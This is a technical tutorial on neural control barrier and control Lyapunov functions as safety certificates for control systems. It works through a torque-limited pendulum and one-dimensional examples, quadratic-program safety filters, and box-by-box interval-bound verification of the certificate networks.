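# Neural control barrier functions and neural control Lyapunov functions as verified safety certificates

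## Control systems, safe sets and networks used as certificates

A control barrier function is a function of a machine's state that proves a controller can keep the machine inside a set of safe states. A control Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that a controller can steer the machine to a target state. Control engineers use both on walking robots and cars. For a long time they designed these functions by hand or searched for them among polynomials, but more recently they have trained neural networks to serve as them. A neural control barrier function (neural CBF) is a network b(x) proposed as a barrier function, and a neural control Lyapunov function (neural CLF) is a network V(x) proposed as a Lyapunov function.

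Training produces only a candidate for either function. The candidate is a certificate, a proof about the machine's behavior, only if certain inequalities hold at every state in a region. Training tests those inequalities at finitely many states. Verification is the separate task of proving that they hold throughout the region, or of finding a counterexample, a state at which one of them fails.

### A pendulum with limited torque

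Take a rigid pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Its state x has two entries, the angle θ from upright and the angular speed θ̇, and the control u is the motor's torque. With the parameters that Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, chose for their experiments, the motion obeys

θ̈ = 14.7 sin θ − 0.3 θ̇ + 3u, with −12 ≤ u ≤ 12.

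The first term is gravity pulling the pendulum away from upright, the second is friction, and the third is the motor. This is a control-affine system, which has the general form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, with u in U.

Here f describes how the state moves when the motor is off, g describes how the control acts on it, and U is the set of controls allowed by the input limits. For the pendulum, f(x) = (θ̇, 14.7 sin θ − 0.3 θ̇) and g(x) = (0, 3). "Affine" means only that, at any fixed state, the velocity ẋ changes in proportion to u, so f and g may still depend on the state in complicated ways. Nearly all computation in this subject depends on this proportionality.

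A feedback controller is a rule π that assigns a control u = π(x) to each state. Substituting this rule into the dynamics gives the closed-loop system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)π(x), which has no control input left to choose. The theory requires f, g and π to be locally Lipschitz (near any state, their outputs change by at most a constant times the change in state), so that exactly one trajectory passes through each state.

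Wang and colleagues required the pendulum to stay within 150 degrees of upright and below 4 radians per second in either direction. The states within those bounds form the admissible set, which is everything the safety specification permits. Some admissible states are still unsafe, because no available torque can keep the pendulum within the bounds. For example, a pendulum at 145 degrees, swinging outward at 4 radians per second, needs about 15 degrees of travel to stop at full opposing torque, but it is only 5 degrees from the limit.

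A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted control can keep the system inside for all time. The pendulum's admissible set is not control invariant, because from some states near its edges no permitted control can keep the pendulum inside. A barrier function must therefore supply a smaller set, the certified set of states where b(x) ≥ 0, that lies within the admissible set and is control invariant. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) call the admissible set the "allowable set" and the certified set the "safe set". The certified set also needs to be large enough to be useful. A tiny region around upright may well be control invariant, but a certificate for it would forbid almost all of the pendulum's useful motion.

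### One inequality at each state

Simulation alone cannot establish that a set is invariant under the closed-loop system. Each run checks only whether the trajectory from one starting state leaves the set within a finite time, and there are infinitely many starting states.

A certificate replaces the runs with a condition on single states. If b does not decrease on the boundary of the certified set, where b(x) = 0, the state cannot cross to the side where b is negative. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that, for a system without inputs and a smooth b whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when the time derivative of b is nonnegative at every boundary state. Checking this condition does not require solving the differential equation.

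The chain rule gives the derivative:

ḃ(x, u) = ∇b(x)·f(x) + ∇b(x)·g(x)u = L_f b(x) + L_g b(x)u.

L_f b and L_g b are Lie derivatives, the rates at which b changes as the state moves along f and along g. For the pendulum, L_g b is three times the partial derivative of b with respect to θ̇. If b depends on the angle alone, say b = (5π/6)² − θ², then L_g b is zero everywhere. The torque then does not appear in the formula for ḃ, so it cannot help satisfy a single inequality on ḃ. A useful b must take speed into account, as the braking example suggests.

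This way of arguing for safety comes from the study of stability, where the theory of Lyapunov functions is more than a century old. A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and never increases along the closed-loop system's trajectories. Artstein and Sontag later recognized that V can be used without first choosing a controller, as long as some control at each state makes V decrease fast enough. A V with this property is a control Lyapunov function.

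Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* introduced the barrier certificate, a function whose zero level set separates an unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in a given initial set. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a walking robot's foot strikes the ground. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extended the method to random disturbances, giving an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe region.

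Early barrier conditions for systems with controls required a control that keeps b from ever decreasing, even deep inside the set. This is far too strict, because a pendulum obeying it could never move closer to the boundary than it already was. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) relaxed the condition to ḃ ≥ −α(b), where α is an extended class K function, a strictly increasing function on the real line with α(0) = 0. This lets b fall quickly far from the boundary, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary, where the condition reduces to Nagumo's. The paper also showed that the relaxed condition loses very little generality, since a suitable α always exists for a compact invariant set with a smooth b.

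### From polynomials to networks

For systems with polynomial dynamics, b can be found with sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². Finding such a decomposition means finding a positive semidefinite matrix, which convex optimisation does well. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* applied this method to barrier certificates. *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (Clark, 2021) applied it to control barrier functions by showing that a polynomial control barrier function is valid exactly when a family of polynomial equations has no solution. A sum-of-squares proof covers the whole continuum of states, and a proof for a neural certificate must do the same.

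*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) explains that researchers turned to networks because of this method's limits. The dynamics must be polynomial, and the pendulum's sin θ term is not. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials. The problem also stops being convex when one searches for the certificate and the controller together, so practitioners fix one, improve the other, and alternate. The approach is still useful within these limits. Ames and colleagues' 2019 survey reports that this alternation produced barrier functions for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

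A neural network is a richer family to search in. A feedforward network passes the state through a chain of layers,

z₁ = σ(W₁x + r₁), zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ), b(x) = Ωᵀz_L + ψ,

where the matrices Wᵢ and the vectors rᵢ and Ω, with the number ψ, are the parameters that training adjusts, L is the number of hidden layers, and σ is a fixed activation function that acts on each entry separately. With enough neurons such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Polynomials can do that as well, but Dawson and colleagues argue that networks scale better: the parameters in a network's first layer grow in proportion to the state dimension n, while the number of monomials of degree d grows like n to the power d. The comparison is rough, because the width of a layer and the degree of a polynomial measure different things.

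The two most common activations are the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. A ReLU network gives a function made of flat pieces joined along creases. For example, two ReLU neurons can produce max(0, θ) + max(0, −θ) = |θ|, which has a corner at zero. The tanh function is smooth and has a derivative everywhere. Barrier theory for continuous time uses the gradient ∇b, which a ReLU network lacks on its creases, so Dawson and colleagues advise smooth activations in that setting. The main advantage of ReLU networks is that each flat piece is simple to analyse exactly.

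The networks can be very small. For the pendulum, Wang and colleagues used a 1.2-kilobyte network with one hidden layer of 36 tanh neurons. But *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) points out that sum-of-squares techniques, which researchers had relied on for proofs before moving to networks, do not carry over directly because activation functions are not polynomials.

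### Between the samples

Let q(x) be the margin by which a required inequality holds at state x, negative if the inequality fails. The training program samples states x₁, …, x_N and penalizes violations by lowering the average of max(0, −q(xⱼ)), usually alongside other terms. If this average is zero, q is nonnegative at all N samples, but it may still be negative at other states.

A one-dimensional picture makes the point. Sample the interval from 0 to 1 at the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Let

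s(x) = max(0, x − 0.42) − 2 max(0, x − 0.45) + max(0, x − 0.48),

which is a small tent, zero outside the stretch from 0.42 to 0.48 and 0.03 high at its middle. Now let q(x) = 0.1 − 10 s(x). At all eleven samples q equals 0.1, so the loss is exactly zero, with some margin to spare. At x = 0.45 q equals −0.2, and the condition fails everywhere between 0.43 and 0.47. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build this. More samples would catch this particular tent, and a narrower tent would slip between them.

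Ruling out the tent requires knowing how fast q can change. If q has Lipschitz constant K (it never changes by more than K per unit of distance) and neighbouring grid points lie 2τ apart, then a margin of at least Kτ at every grid point proves the condition in between. In the example, K is 10 and τ is 0.05, so the proof would need a margin of 0.5, but the margin at the samples is 0.1. A finer grid reduces the required margin, but the number of points grows steeply with dimension. A spacing of 0.01 takes 101 points on a unit interval and about a trillion in a six-dimensional unit cube. A satellite's position and velocity together have six dimensions.

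Trained networks do have such gaps. Wang and colleagues trained their pendulum network on 100,000 fixed states for 200 epochs, then tested it on a denser set and found regions that violated the barrier condition. They also trained a network on a million states by an earlier method, and it violated the condition at 0.0013 per cent of the points on a million-point grid, or about 13 points. That error rate would be very good for a regression problem, but it fails as a proof of safety because one bad state on the boundary can be enough to let a trajectory leave the safe set.

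Statistical bounds use many samples to infer that the condition probably holds nearly everywhere. Dawson and colleagues say that these bounds take little computation but give only a soft guarantee. A firm guarantee requires a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never accepts an invalid certificate, and complete if it decides every case given enough time. Testing on a grid can refute a certificate, but accepting every certificate that passes the test is not sound, however fine the grid.

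Safety depends on soundness, while completeness is often given up for speed. The verifier of Wang and colleagues computes guaranteed bounds on the network over small boxes of states. If the bounds lie on the required side of zero, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the network may violate the condition or the bounds may be too loose, and below a minimum box size the verifier stops without determining which. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues instead derived necessary and sufficient conditions for ReLU networks, so a failure means that the certificate has a real defect. Exact verification has required heavy computation. In 2022, Dawson and colleagues cited an exact method based on mixed-integer programming that had been demonstrated only on networks of up to 16 neurons.

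### The safety filter

A valid barrier function does its work while the machine runs. Suppose some other controller k, perhaps a learned policy with no guarantees at all, asks for the control k(x). A safety filter changes the request as little as possible so that the barrier condition holds:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² over u in U

subject to L_f b(x) + L_g b(x)u ≥ −α(b(x)).

Because the system is control-affine, the constraint is linear in u. When the input limits are linear too, the filter solves a quadratic program, which computers can do very fast. Ames and colleagues (2016) mention related controllers running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars. The filter is also modular, and Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues present it in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* as something engineers can add to any controller.

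With no input limits, the filter's output has a closed form. Let s = L_f b + L_g b k + α(b) be the slack that the request k leaves. If s ≥ 0, the filter passes k through unchanged. Otherwise it returns k − s(L_g b)ᵀ/‖L_g b‖², the nearest control that satisfies the constraint. Suppose that at some state of the pendulum L_f b = −5, L_g b = −1 and α(b) = 2. The constraint is u ≤ −3, so the filter passes a request for −8 unchanged and replaces a request for +4 with −3.

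Engineers often add a control Lyapunov function to the same program as a second constraint, with a penalised slack variable. When safety and progress towards the target conflict, the safety constraint stays strict and the progress constraint is relaxed. The machine can then get stuck. Dawson and colleagues warn of deadlock where no safe direction leads closer to the goal, and *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies unwanted equilibria, limit cycles and unbounded trajectories in filtered systems. Filtering can also reduce performance. When Wang and colleagues put a neural CBF filter around a reinforcement learner steering a point robot past an obstacle, no training run collided, whereas several did without the filter, but the filtered learner settled at a lower reward.

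A filter's most serious failure is when no permitted control satisfies its constraint. If L_f b in the pendulum example were −20, the constraint would become u ≤ −18, which a motor limited to ±12 cannot satisfy. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats this conflict between safety and actuator limits for linear systems, where the polyhedron of states at which a solution exists can be described explicitly. A neural CBF on a nonlinear system has no such description. The program has a solution at a given state exactly when the barrier condition holds there, so verifying the network proves that the filter will always find a permitted control.

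## The barrier condition and the states where it must hold

A proof of the barrier condition is only as useful as the region it covers. Written out in full, the condition at a state x is

sup over u in U of [∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u)] ≥ −α(b(x)).

The left side is the highest rate of change of b that any permitted control can produce at x. It can be negative, in which case b falls whatever the controller does. The right side is the lowest rate the designer will accept. The condition holds if at least one permitted control produces a rate at least that high, and the filter decides later which control to apply.

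### What α allows and what it demands

Wang and colleagues fix α(b) = γb, with γ = 0.5 in their experiments. If a controller keeps ḃ ≥ −γb along a trajectory, then b(t) never drops below b(0)e^(−γt), the curve b would follow if ḃ = −γb.

Inside the certified set, b may shrink towards zero but never reaches it in finite time. On the boundary, γ has no effect. Outside the set, b is negative and −α(b) is positive, so b must rise. With γ = 0.5, any violation at least halves every 1.4 seconds.

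Raising γ therefore gives the controller more freedom inside the certified set but requires a faster return from outside it, which the motor may not be strong enough to produce.

### The best control lies at a corner of the input limits

The supremum looks like an optimisation problem at every state, but for box-shaped input limits it has a formula. Let cⱼ be the j-th entry of L_g b(x), and let input uⱼ range from −rⱼ to rⱼ. The control enters the left side only through the sum c₁u₁ + … + c_m u_m, and each term contains one input. The sum is largest when every uⱼ sits at its upper limit if cⱼ is positive and at its lower limit if cⱼ is negative. If cⱼ is zero, the choice does not matter. A best control therefore always lies at a vertex of the box, and

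sup over u of [L_f b(x) + L_g b(x)u] = L_f b(x) + r₁|c₁| + … + r_m|c_m|.

For the pendulum of the previous section, with torque limits of ±12 and g(x) = (0, 3), the last part is 36|∂b/∂θ̇|. Asymmetric limits only add a constant offset to each input. Zhang and colleagues allow any polyhedron of controls, and if it is bounded, a linear function still reaches its maximum at a vertex.

The best vertex is useful for checking the condition but makes a poor controller, because it jumps from one side of the box to the other whenever some cⱼ changes sign.

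### An example that can be checked by hand

Take a system with a single state and a single input,

ẋ = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1 and admissible set |x| ≤ 2.

The drift pushes the state away from zero, more strongly as the distance grows. At |x| = 1, the strongest opposing control exactly cancels the drift. Beyond that, no control can stop the state from moving farther away, so the largest control invariant set is |x| ≤ 1, which is half the admissible set.

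Try b = 1 − x². Here L_f b = −2x² and L_g b = −2x, so by the vertex formula the best achievable ḃ is 2|x| − 2x². With α(b) = b, the left side of the condition minus the right side is

2|x| − 2x² + 1 − x² = (1 − |x|)(1 + 3|x|).

This margin is nonnegative exactly when |x| ≤ 1, so the condition holds on the whole certified set. The condition fails at |x| = 1.5, where the margin is −2.75.

γ determines how early the filter starts restricting the control. At x = 0.5, the filter permits controls up to 0.25 when γ = 1 and every control the motor can produce when γ = 10. At x = 0.9, the upper limits are about −0.79 when γ = 1 and about 0.16 when γ = 10. At x = 1, the only permitted control is u = −1 for any γ.

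The condition fails at every |x| > 1 for any choice of γ, because the margin, (1 − |x|)(2|x| + γ(1 + |x|)), is negative there. Nonlinear choices of α also fail, since the condition requires b to increase wherever it is negative, and b decreases even under the best control when |x| > 1.

Now suppose training had produced b = 2.25 − x², whose candidate safe set is the larger interval |x| ≤ 1.5. At its boundary the highest achievable ḃ is −4.5 + 3 = −1.5, but the condition requires at least zero. Since α(0) = 0, no choice of α makes this candidate valid either. A third candidate, b = 0.81 − x², has the smaller set |x| ≤ 0.9 and satisfies the condition at its boundary with some margin. The table gives the lowest margin of each candidate over three possible domains, with α(b) = b.

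| Candidate | Boundary of certified set | Whole certified set | Whole admissible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 − x² | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| b = 0.81 − x² | 0.18 | 0.18 | −7.19 |
| b = 2.25 − x² | −1.5 | −1.5 | −5.75 |

### What has to be proved

The certified set must lie inside the admissible set, so b must be negative at every state the specification forbids. All three candidates in the table meet this condition, including the invalid one. Containment depends only on the network and the specification, so checking it doesn't show whether the motor is strong enough. Wang and colleagues check containment on the band between the pendulum's admissible set and a slightly larger workspace, which extends to 180 degrees and 5 radians per second. This band is enough because trajectories are continuous and cannot leave the admissible set without entering the band.

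Some permitted control must also satisfy the barrier condition at every state where the chosen theorem requires it. Checking this takes most of the computation because it involves the dynamics, the input limits and the network's gradient together.

The remaining obligations are the regularity assumptions of the theorems that use the inequality to draw conclusions about trajectories. These theorems assume that ∇b is nonzero wherever b = 0 and that the controller is Lipschitz. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues admit that their earlier paper omitted the gradient assumption, although its proof relied on Nagumo's theorem, which requires it. Papers on neural certificates usually repeat these assumptions without checking that they hold.

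### Checking the boundary only

Nagumo's theorem has the smallest domain, since it requires ḃ ≥ 0 only at states where b = 0. It also requires the gradient of b to be nonzero at those states. The gradient then points straight into the set, so ḃ ≥ 0 means that the velocity has no outward component. If the gradient were zero, ḃ would be zero for every velocity, and every velocity would satisfy the condition.

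Zhang and colleagues check the boundary only. This leaves a surface of one dimension less than the state space, and α disappears from the proof, returning only in their safety filter. With a smooth b and no input limits, they note, the check amounts to searching for a state where b = 0, L_g b = 0 and L_f b < 0. If there is none, the set passes, because wherever L_g b is nonzero a large enough control can produce any ḃ at all. The bad candidate b = 2.25 − x² passes this version easily, since L_g b is ±3 on its boundary and a control of size 1.5 would hold the state there. It fails only because the motor stops at 1, so a verifier that leaves out the input limits can accept a set that the real machine cannot stay in. (The networks of Zhang and colleagues are not smooth, and for boundaries with corners Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural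 Barrier Certificates*, use a form of Nagumo's theorem that replaces the gradient with the set's tangent cone, roughly the directions that do not immediately leave it.)

A boundary proof establishes that the set can be kept invariant, but it gives little guidance for control inside the set. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) observe in *Characterizing Safety* that a constraint that applies only on the boundary is active on a set of measure zero. The controller is unconstrained until the state reaches the boundary and then has to change abruptly, which makes it sensitive to noise and modelling errors.

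### Checking the whole certified set

Proving the inequality for a particular α throughout the certified set guarantees that the filter has a permitted control at every state in the set. A proof that covers only the boundary does not guarantee this. Suppose that at some interior state b = 1 and the largest achievable ḃ is −3. The set may still be safe, but a filter with α(b) = b has no permitted control there, while one with α(b) = 3b does.

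On its own, though, this check can accept a set that is not invariant. Konda and colleagues give an example with no input, ẋ = −1 and b = x³. The certified set is x ≥ 0, and the state leaves it. Yet ḃ = −3x² = −3b^(2/3) at every certified state, so the inequality holds with α(b) = 3b^(2/3), extended to negative b so that it keeps increasing. The state can cross the boundary because the gradient 3x² vanishes there. The same inequality fails at negative x, so checking slightly outside the set would have revealed the error.

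### Checking the whole admissible set

Wang and colleagues require the inequality to hold at every admissible state, including those outside the certified set. This means b must rise wherever it is negative, so the function equal to −b outside the set and zero inside it is a Lyapunov function for the set, as Ames and colleagues showed in 2016. The set is then asymptotically stable, provided that it is compact or that trajectories exist for all time. If noise or a modelling error pushes the machine slightly outside the set, the same controller brings it back.

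It is also a stronger requirement than safety. Konda and colleagues give the example ẋ = x with b = x. The set x ≥ 0 is invariant, but every state outside it moves further away, so no extended class K function satisfies the inequality at those states.

The example ẋ = x + u has the same problem, and a better network would not fix it. Take any smooth b whose certified set stops short of x = 2. Between the right edge of that set and x = 2, b is negative, so the condition requires ḃ to be positive. But b reaches a minimum somewhere on this interval. If the minimum is before x = 2, the gradient there is zero, so ḃ is zero for every control. If it is at x = 2, b is not increasing there and every permitted control moves the state right, so ḃ cannot be positive. The condition therefore fails somewhere in the admissible set for every such b, even though the controller u = −x keeps the set |x| ≤ 1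 invariant.

The argument about interior points holds in any dimension. The condition fails at any admissible state where b is negative and its gradient is zero, so a network that passes the whole-set check has no interior local minima or saddle points outside its certified set. The pendulum network of Wang and colleagues passed this check. In two dimensions, the lowest values of b can lie along edges of the admissible set from which the state can move inward.

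Requiring the inequality to hold on a neighbourhood of the certified set is a sensible compromise. The candidate b = 0.81 − x² with α(b) = b satisfies it out to |x| ≈ 0.95, so a state displaced from 0.90 to 0.94 will return. With α(b) = 0.1b, the inequality holds out to about 0.99, but the return is slower. The designer gives up a tenth of the largest invariant set to gain some tolerance to disturbances, which seems worthwhile for most machines.

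### When a suitable α exists

Ames and colleagues showed in 2016 that a compact invariant set always has a suitable α, so for such a set a boundary proof implies that the barrier condition holds on the whole certified set for some α. This result also needs the gradient premise. The proof first defines α(r), for each r ≥ 0, as the negative of the minimum of ḃ over all states with 0 ≤ b ≤ r. The minimum exists because these states form a compact set. As r grows, the minimum can only fall or stay the same, so α never decreases, and Nagumo's theorem gives α(0) ≤ 0. The suitable α is then a strictly increasing function that is zero at zero and never below this one.

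The theorem assumes a control law that already keeps the set invariant. Finding a suitable control at each boundary state separately is not quite enough to satisfy this assumption, because the separate choices must also form a Lipschitz controller. The theorem also does not provide an α outside the set, as the example showed.

Wang and colleagues fix α(b) = γb in advance. Another result in the 2016 paper shows that this is not a serious restriction if ḃ is strictly positive on the boundary. Close to the boundary, ḃ is still positive, so any γ works. Everywhere else, b stays above some positive number, so the largest value of −ḃ/b is finite and γ need only exceed it. Konda and colleagues drop the strict inequality. They show that a locally Lipschitz function can replace α if b is twice continuously differentiable, has a nonzero gradient on the boundary, and has compact level bands (the states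 with |b| ≤ δ). On a compact certified set, some line γb lies above any such function, so a linear α is again enough.

A tanh network has all the derivatives this requires, but the value of γ can still cause verification to fail. If γ = 0.5 is too small, the verifier will reject a set that is in fact invariant, so the designer should try a larger γ before retraining.

All of this requires the certified set to be compact. Ames and colleagues give the system ẋ₁ = −x₂/2, ẋ₂ = 1 − x₁³ with b = x₂ − x₁², whose certified set is the unbounded region above a parabola. On the boundary, ḃ = 1. But at any level b = r > 0, ḃ = 1 + r x₁, which has no lower bound as x₁ → −∞, so no α satisfies the barrier condition. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, add that for an unbounded set, one function may fail as a barrier function while another function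 describing the same set succeeds. Neural verifiers mostly avoid the problem by working in bounded boxes.

### Does the gradient of a tanh network vanish on the boundary?

Wang and colleagues do not check the gradient premise. They argue that the slope of tanh is always positive, so the network's gradient can vanish only if the weights are zero or terms in the linear layers cancel exactly, and that almost surely neither happens.

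Every smooth network with a bounded certified set that has an interior reaches a maximum inside that set, where its gradient is zero. For example, the two-neuron network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) peaks at x = 0. The argument is therefore too broad if taken literally, because cancellation is ordinary in general and rare only at states where b is exactly zero.

Rare does not mean impossible. Consider

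b(x) = 2 tanh x − tanh 2x = 2t³/(1 + t²), where t = tanh x.

A network b with two tanh neurons can be positive for x > 0, negative for x < 0, and have zero gradient at the boundary x = 0. With the dynamics ẋ = −1, ḃ = 0 at the boundary, so the boundary check accepts the network even though the state moves straight out of the set. Adding 0.01 to the output bias shifts the boundary to about x = −0.17, where the gradient is about 0.17. This makes ḃ negative at the boundary, so the check correctly rejects the network.

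This sensitivity to the bias is general. By Sard's theorem, the values that a smooth function takes at points of zero gradient form a set of measure zero, so for almost every output bias, no such point lies on the level set b = 0. The conclusion of Wang and colleagues is therefore right for generic parameters, though for a different reason from the one they give. But a result about almost all networks doesn't guarantee that the condition holds for the particular network a verifier has to certify.

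Wang and colleagues' method does not need a nonzero gradient to guarantee invariance. Konda and colleagues proved that when the inequality holds on an open set containing the certified set, with a locally Lipschitz α and α(0) = 0, the certified set is invariant whether or not the gradient vanishes. Wang and colleagues use a linear α and check the inequality on the whole admissible set. Their containment check also shows that b is negative on the boundary of that set, so the certified set lies in its interior, which is the open set the theorem requires. In the two-neuron example with α(b) = 0.5b, the inequality fails immediately on either side of zero, so their verifier would have rejected the network.

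A method that checks only the boundary of a smooth network has no such protection and should prove the premise that the gradient is nonzero wherever b = 0. This should add little work if the verifier already computes interval bounds on the gradient, because it is enough to show that each box that might contain a state with b = 0 has a partial derivative that is strictly positive or strictly negative throughout the box.

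### Whether the controller can be Lipschitz

A valid barrier function does not guarantee a well-behaved controller. Mestres and Cortés cite a case in which the smallest control that satisfies the inequality at each state is unbounded. The filter's closed form suggests why. Its correction has size s/‖L_g b‖, where s is the shortfall the filter must make up, so the correction grows without bound if L_g b approaches zero faster than s does. Input limits keep the control bounded, but it can still be discontinuous.

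For systems that are not control-affine, the difficulty can be worse. Mestres and Cortés construct such a system, with the disc x² + y² ≤ 10 as its certified set. Its adequate controls form an interval around u = −1 when x < 2 and another around u = 1 when x > 1, so both intervals are available when 1 < x < 2. The intervals never touch, so the control must jump from one to the other as the state crosses the disc, even though an adequate control exists at every state and satisfies the condition strictly on the boundary. This particular failure cannot occur in a control-affine system with convex input limits, because the adequate controls at each state form a single convex set.

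Mestres and Cortés also collect two results for control-affine systems with compact certified sets and unconstrained u. If the inequality is strict on the boundary, the smallest control that satisfies it is locally Lipschitz. If the inequality can be satisfied on an open set containing the certified set, some Lipschitz safe controller exists. A verifier can establish strictness by proving that the margin exceeds a small positive number rather than zero. Wang and colleagues train towards a margin of 0.05 but prove only the non-strict inequality.

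With input limits, the filter must still be checked for Lipschitz continuity, which the invariance theorem requires. In the example with b = 1 − x² and α(b) = b, only one allowed control satisfies the inequality at each of x = ±1, so the inequality is not strict there. If the requested control is always zero, the filter leaves it unchanged while |x| ≤ 0.577. For larger positive x, it applies u = (1 − 3x²)/(2x), which falls continuously to −1 at x = 1 and never changes by more than 3 per unit of x. The behaviour for negative x is the mirror image, so this filter is Lipschitz and the theorem applies. Wang and colleagues provide no such calculation for the filters built on their networks.

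## Proving the condition box by box with interval bounds

For each box of states, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin of the barrier condition within that box. The box passes if this bound is zero or more. If the bound is well below the true minimum, the verifier must cut the region into far more boxes.

### From one neuron to a whole network

A ReLU neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 2 outputs max(0, z), which bends at zero, but two straight lines enclose it over the whole interval. The upper line joins the endpoints (−1, 0) and (2, 2), so it is (2/3)(z + 1). The lower line can be az for any a from 0 to 1. Here a = 1 is better than a = 0 because it leaves an area of 1.5 between the lines instead of 3. If the interval did not contain zero, the neuron's output would be a straight line over it and need no approximation. For a tanh neuron, the enclosing lines are chords and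 tangents of the curve.

CROWN, a bound propagation method published in 2018, carries such lines through a network. Zhang (2021), one of its inventors, presents it in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* as an efficient but incomplete way to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's prediction.

A network with two neurons shows what the lines gain over plain intervals. Let

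b(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 2.

For x between −1 and 2, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 3, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting these intervals bounds b between −2 and 3. CROWN bounds each neuron by linear functions of x. Over this range of x, ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1, while ReLU(x) lies between x and (2/3)(x + 1). So b is at least (x + 1)/3, which is never negative on this range, and at most (x + 1) − x = 1. The resulting bounds, 0 and 1, happen to be exact. Plain interval bounds are looser because they combine one neuron's value at x = −1 with the other's value at x = 2.

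In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer, and works backwards. For a lower bound, it replaces a neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until the bound depends only on x. Over a box, a linear function a·x + c reaches its minimum at a corner, where it equals its value at the centre minus the sum over i of |aᵢ| times the box's half-width in direction i. CROWN computes a neuron's lines from the interval of the neuron's input, which it finds by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

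The barrier condition also involves the gradient of the network. By the chain rule,

∇b(x) = W₁ᵀD₁W₂ᵀD₂ … W_LᵀD_LΩ,

where Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes σ′ of the neurons in layer i. The weights are fixed, so only the slopes vary over a box. A ReLU neuron has slope 0 or 1, and the slope is uncertain only if the input interval contains zero. A tanh neuron has slope 1 − tanh² z, which ranges from 0.42 to 1 when z lies between −0.5 and 1. Multiplying these ranges through the chain, from the output back to the input, gives a lower and an upper bound on each partial derivative of b.

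### Three separate bounds for each box

Wang and colleagues released a verifier for neural CBFs based on these bounds in November 2023. It first covers the workspace with coarse boxes of radius 0.2 (0.4 wide in each coordinate). In the boxes that cover the forbidden band around the admissible set, it only has to show that the upper bound on b is negative.

The boxes that cover the admissible set take more work. An exact answer would require minimising the margin over each box, a nonlinear program whose solver needs the network's second derivatives, and Wang and colleagues judged this impractical. Their verifier instead computes intervals for b, for each entry of ∇b, and for each entry of the velocity f(x) + g(x)u at one vertex u of the input limits. It lets these quantities vary independently within their intervals. For each coordinate, it takes the smallest product of a gradient value and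 a velocity value, which always occurs at endpoints of the two intervals. It then sums these products and adds γ times the lower bound on b.

If the total is negative, the verifier splits the box and checks the pieces, a method called branch and bound. It stops splitting at a radius of 0.005. Any box that still fails counts as a violation, and the training loop uses its centre as a new training point.

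### The same method on an example with one state

The system ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, together with b = 1 − x² and α(b) = b, is small enough to run by hand. Take the box −0.8 ≤ x ≤ 0.8. On it, b lies between 0.36 and 1, and the gradient −2x lies between −1.6 and 1.6. With u = 0 the velocity is x, between −0.8 and 0.8, so the smallest product is −1.28 and the lower bound is

−1.28 + 0.36 = −0.92.

The result is inconclusive, although the exact margin (1 − |x|)(1 + 3|x|) is at least 0.68 everywhere in the box.

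No single control works for the whole box, because states on both sides must be pushed toward the center. With u = 0 the margin is 1 − 3x², which equals −0.92 at both ends of the box. Using u = −1 throughout is worse, giving −2.52 at x = −0.8. Both are true values of the margin, so the negative bounds aren't caused by loose arithmetic.

Splitting the box at zero fixes this. On the right half, the gradient is between −1.6 and 0, and choosing u = −1 keeps the velocity between −1 and −0.2. Their smallest product is 0, and the lower bound is 0.36. The left half with u = +1 is the mirror image, so two boxes complete the proof.

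The bound of 0.36 is still well below 0.68, this time because interval arithmetic combines the zero gradient at x = 0 with the smallest value of b, which occurs at x = 0.8. Smaller boxes reduce this mismatch. The lower bound is 0.52 on the piece from 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.60 on the piece from 0.6 to 0.8, so the gap to 0.68 halves each time the width halves.

### Why a failed box proves nothing

The method is sound in that a box that passes satisfies the condition throughout, provided that all three intervals contain the quantities they bound. Each step can only widen the range of values the margin might take. Fixing one control for the whole box is also safe, because the best control at each state does at least as well.

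The method is incomplete because a box can fail the check even when the condition holds. If the margin of a smooth network is strictly positive everywhere, small enough boxes will pass, but the verifier may reach its minimum box size first. If the margin is exactly zero at some point, boxes around that point can fail at any size. For example, the function b = 1 − x² has zero margin at x = 1, and the condition fails just beyond it. Any box that straddles x = 1 contains states where the condition fails, so a verifier that has to cover the certified set can finish only if a box edge lies exactly on the set's boundary.

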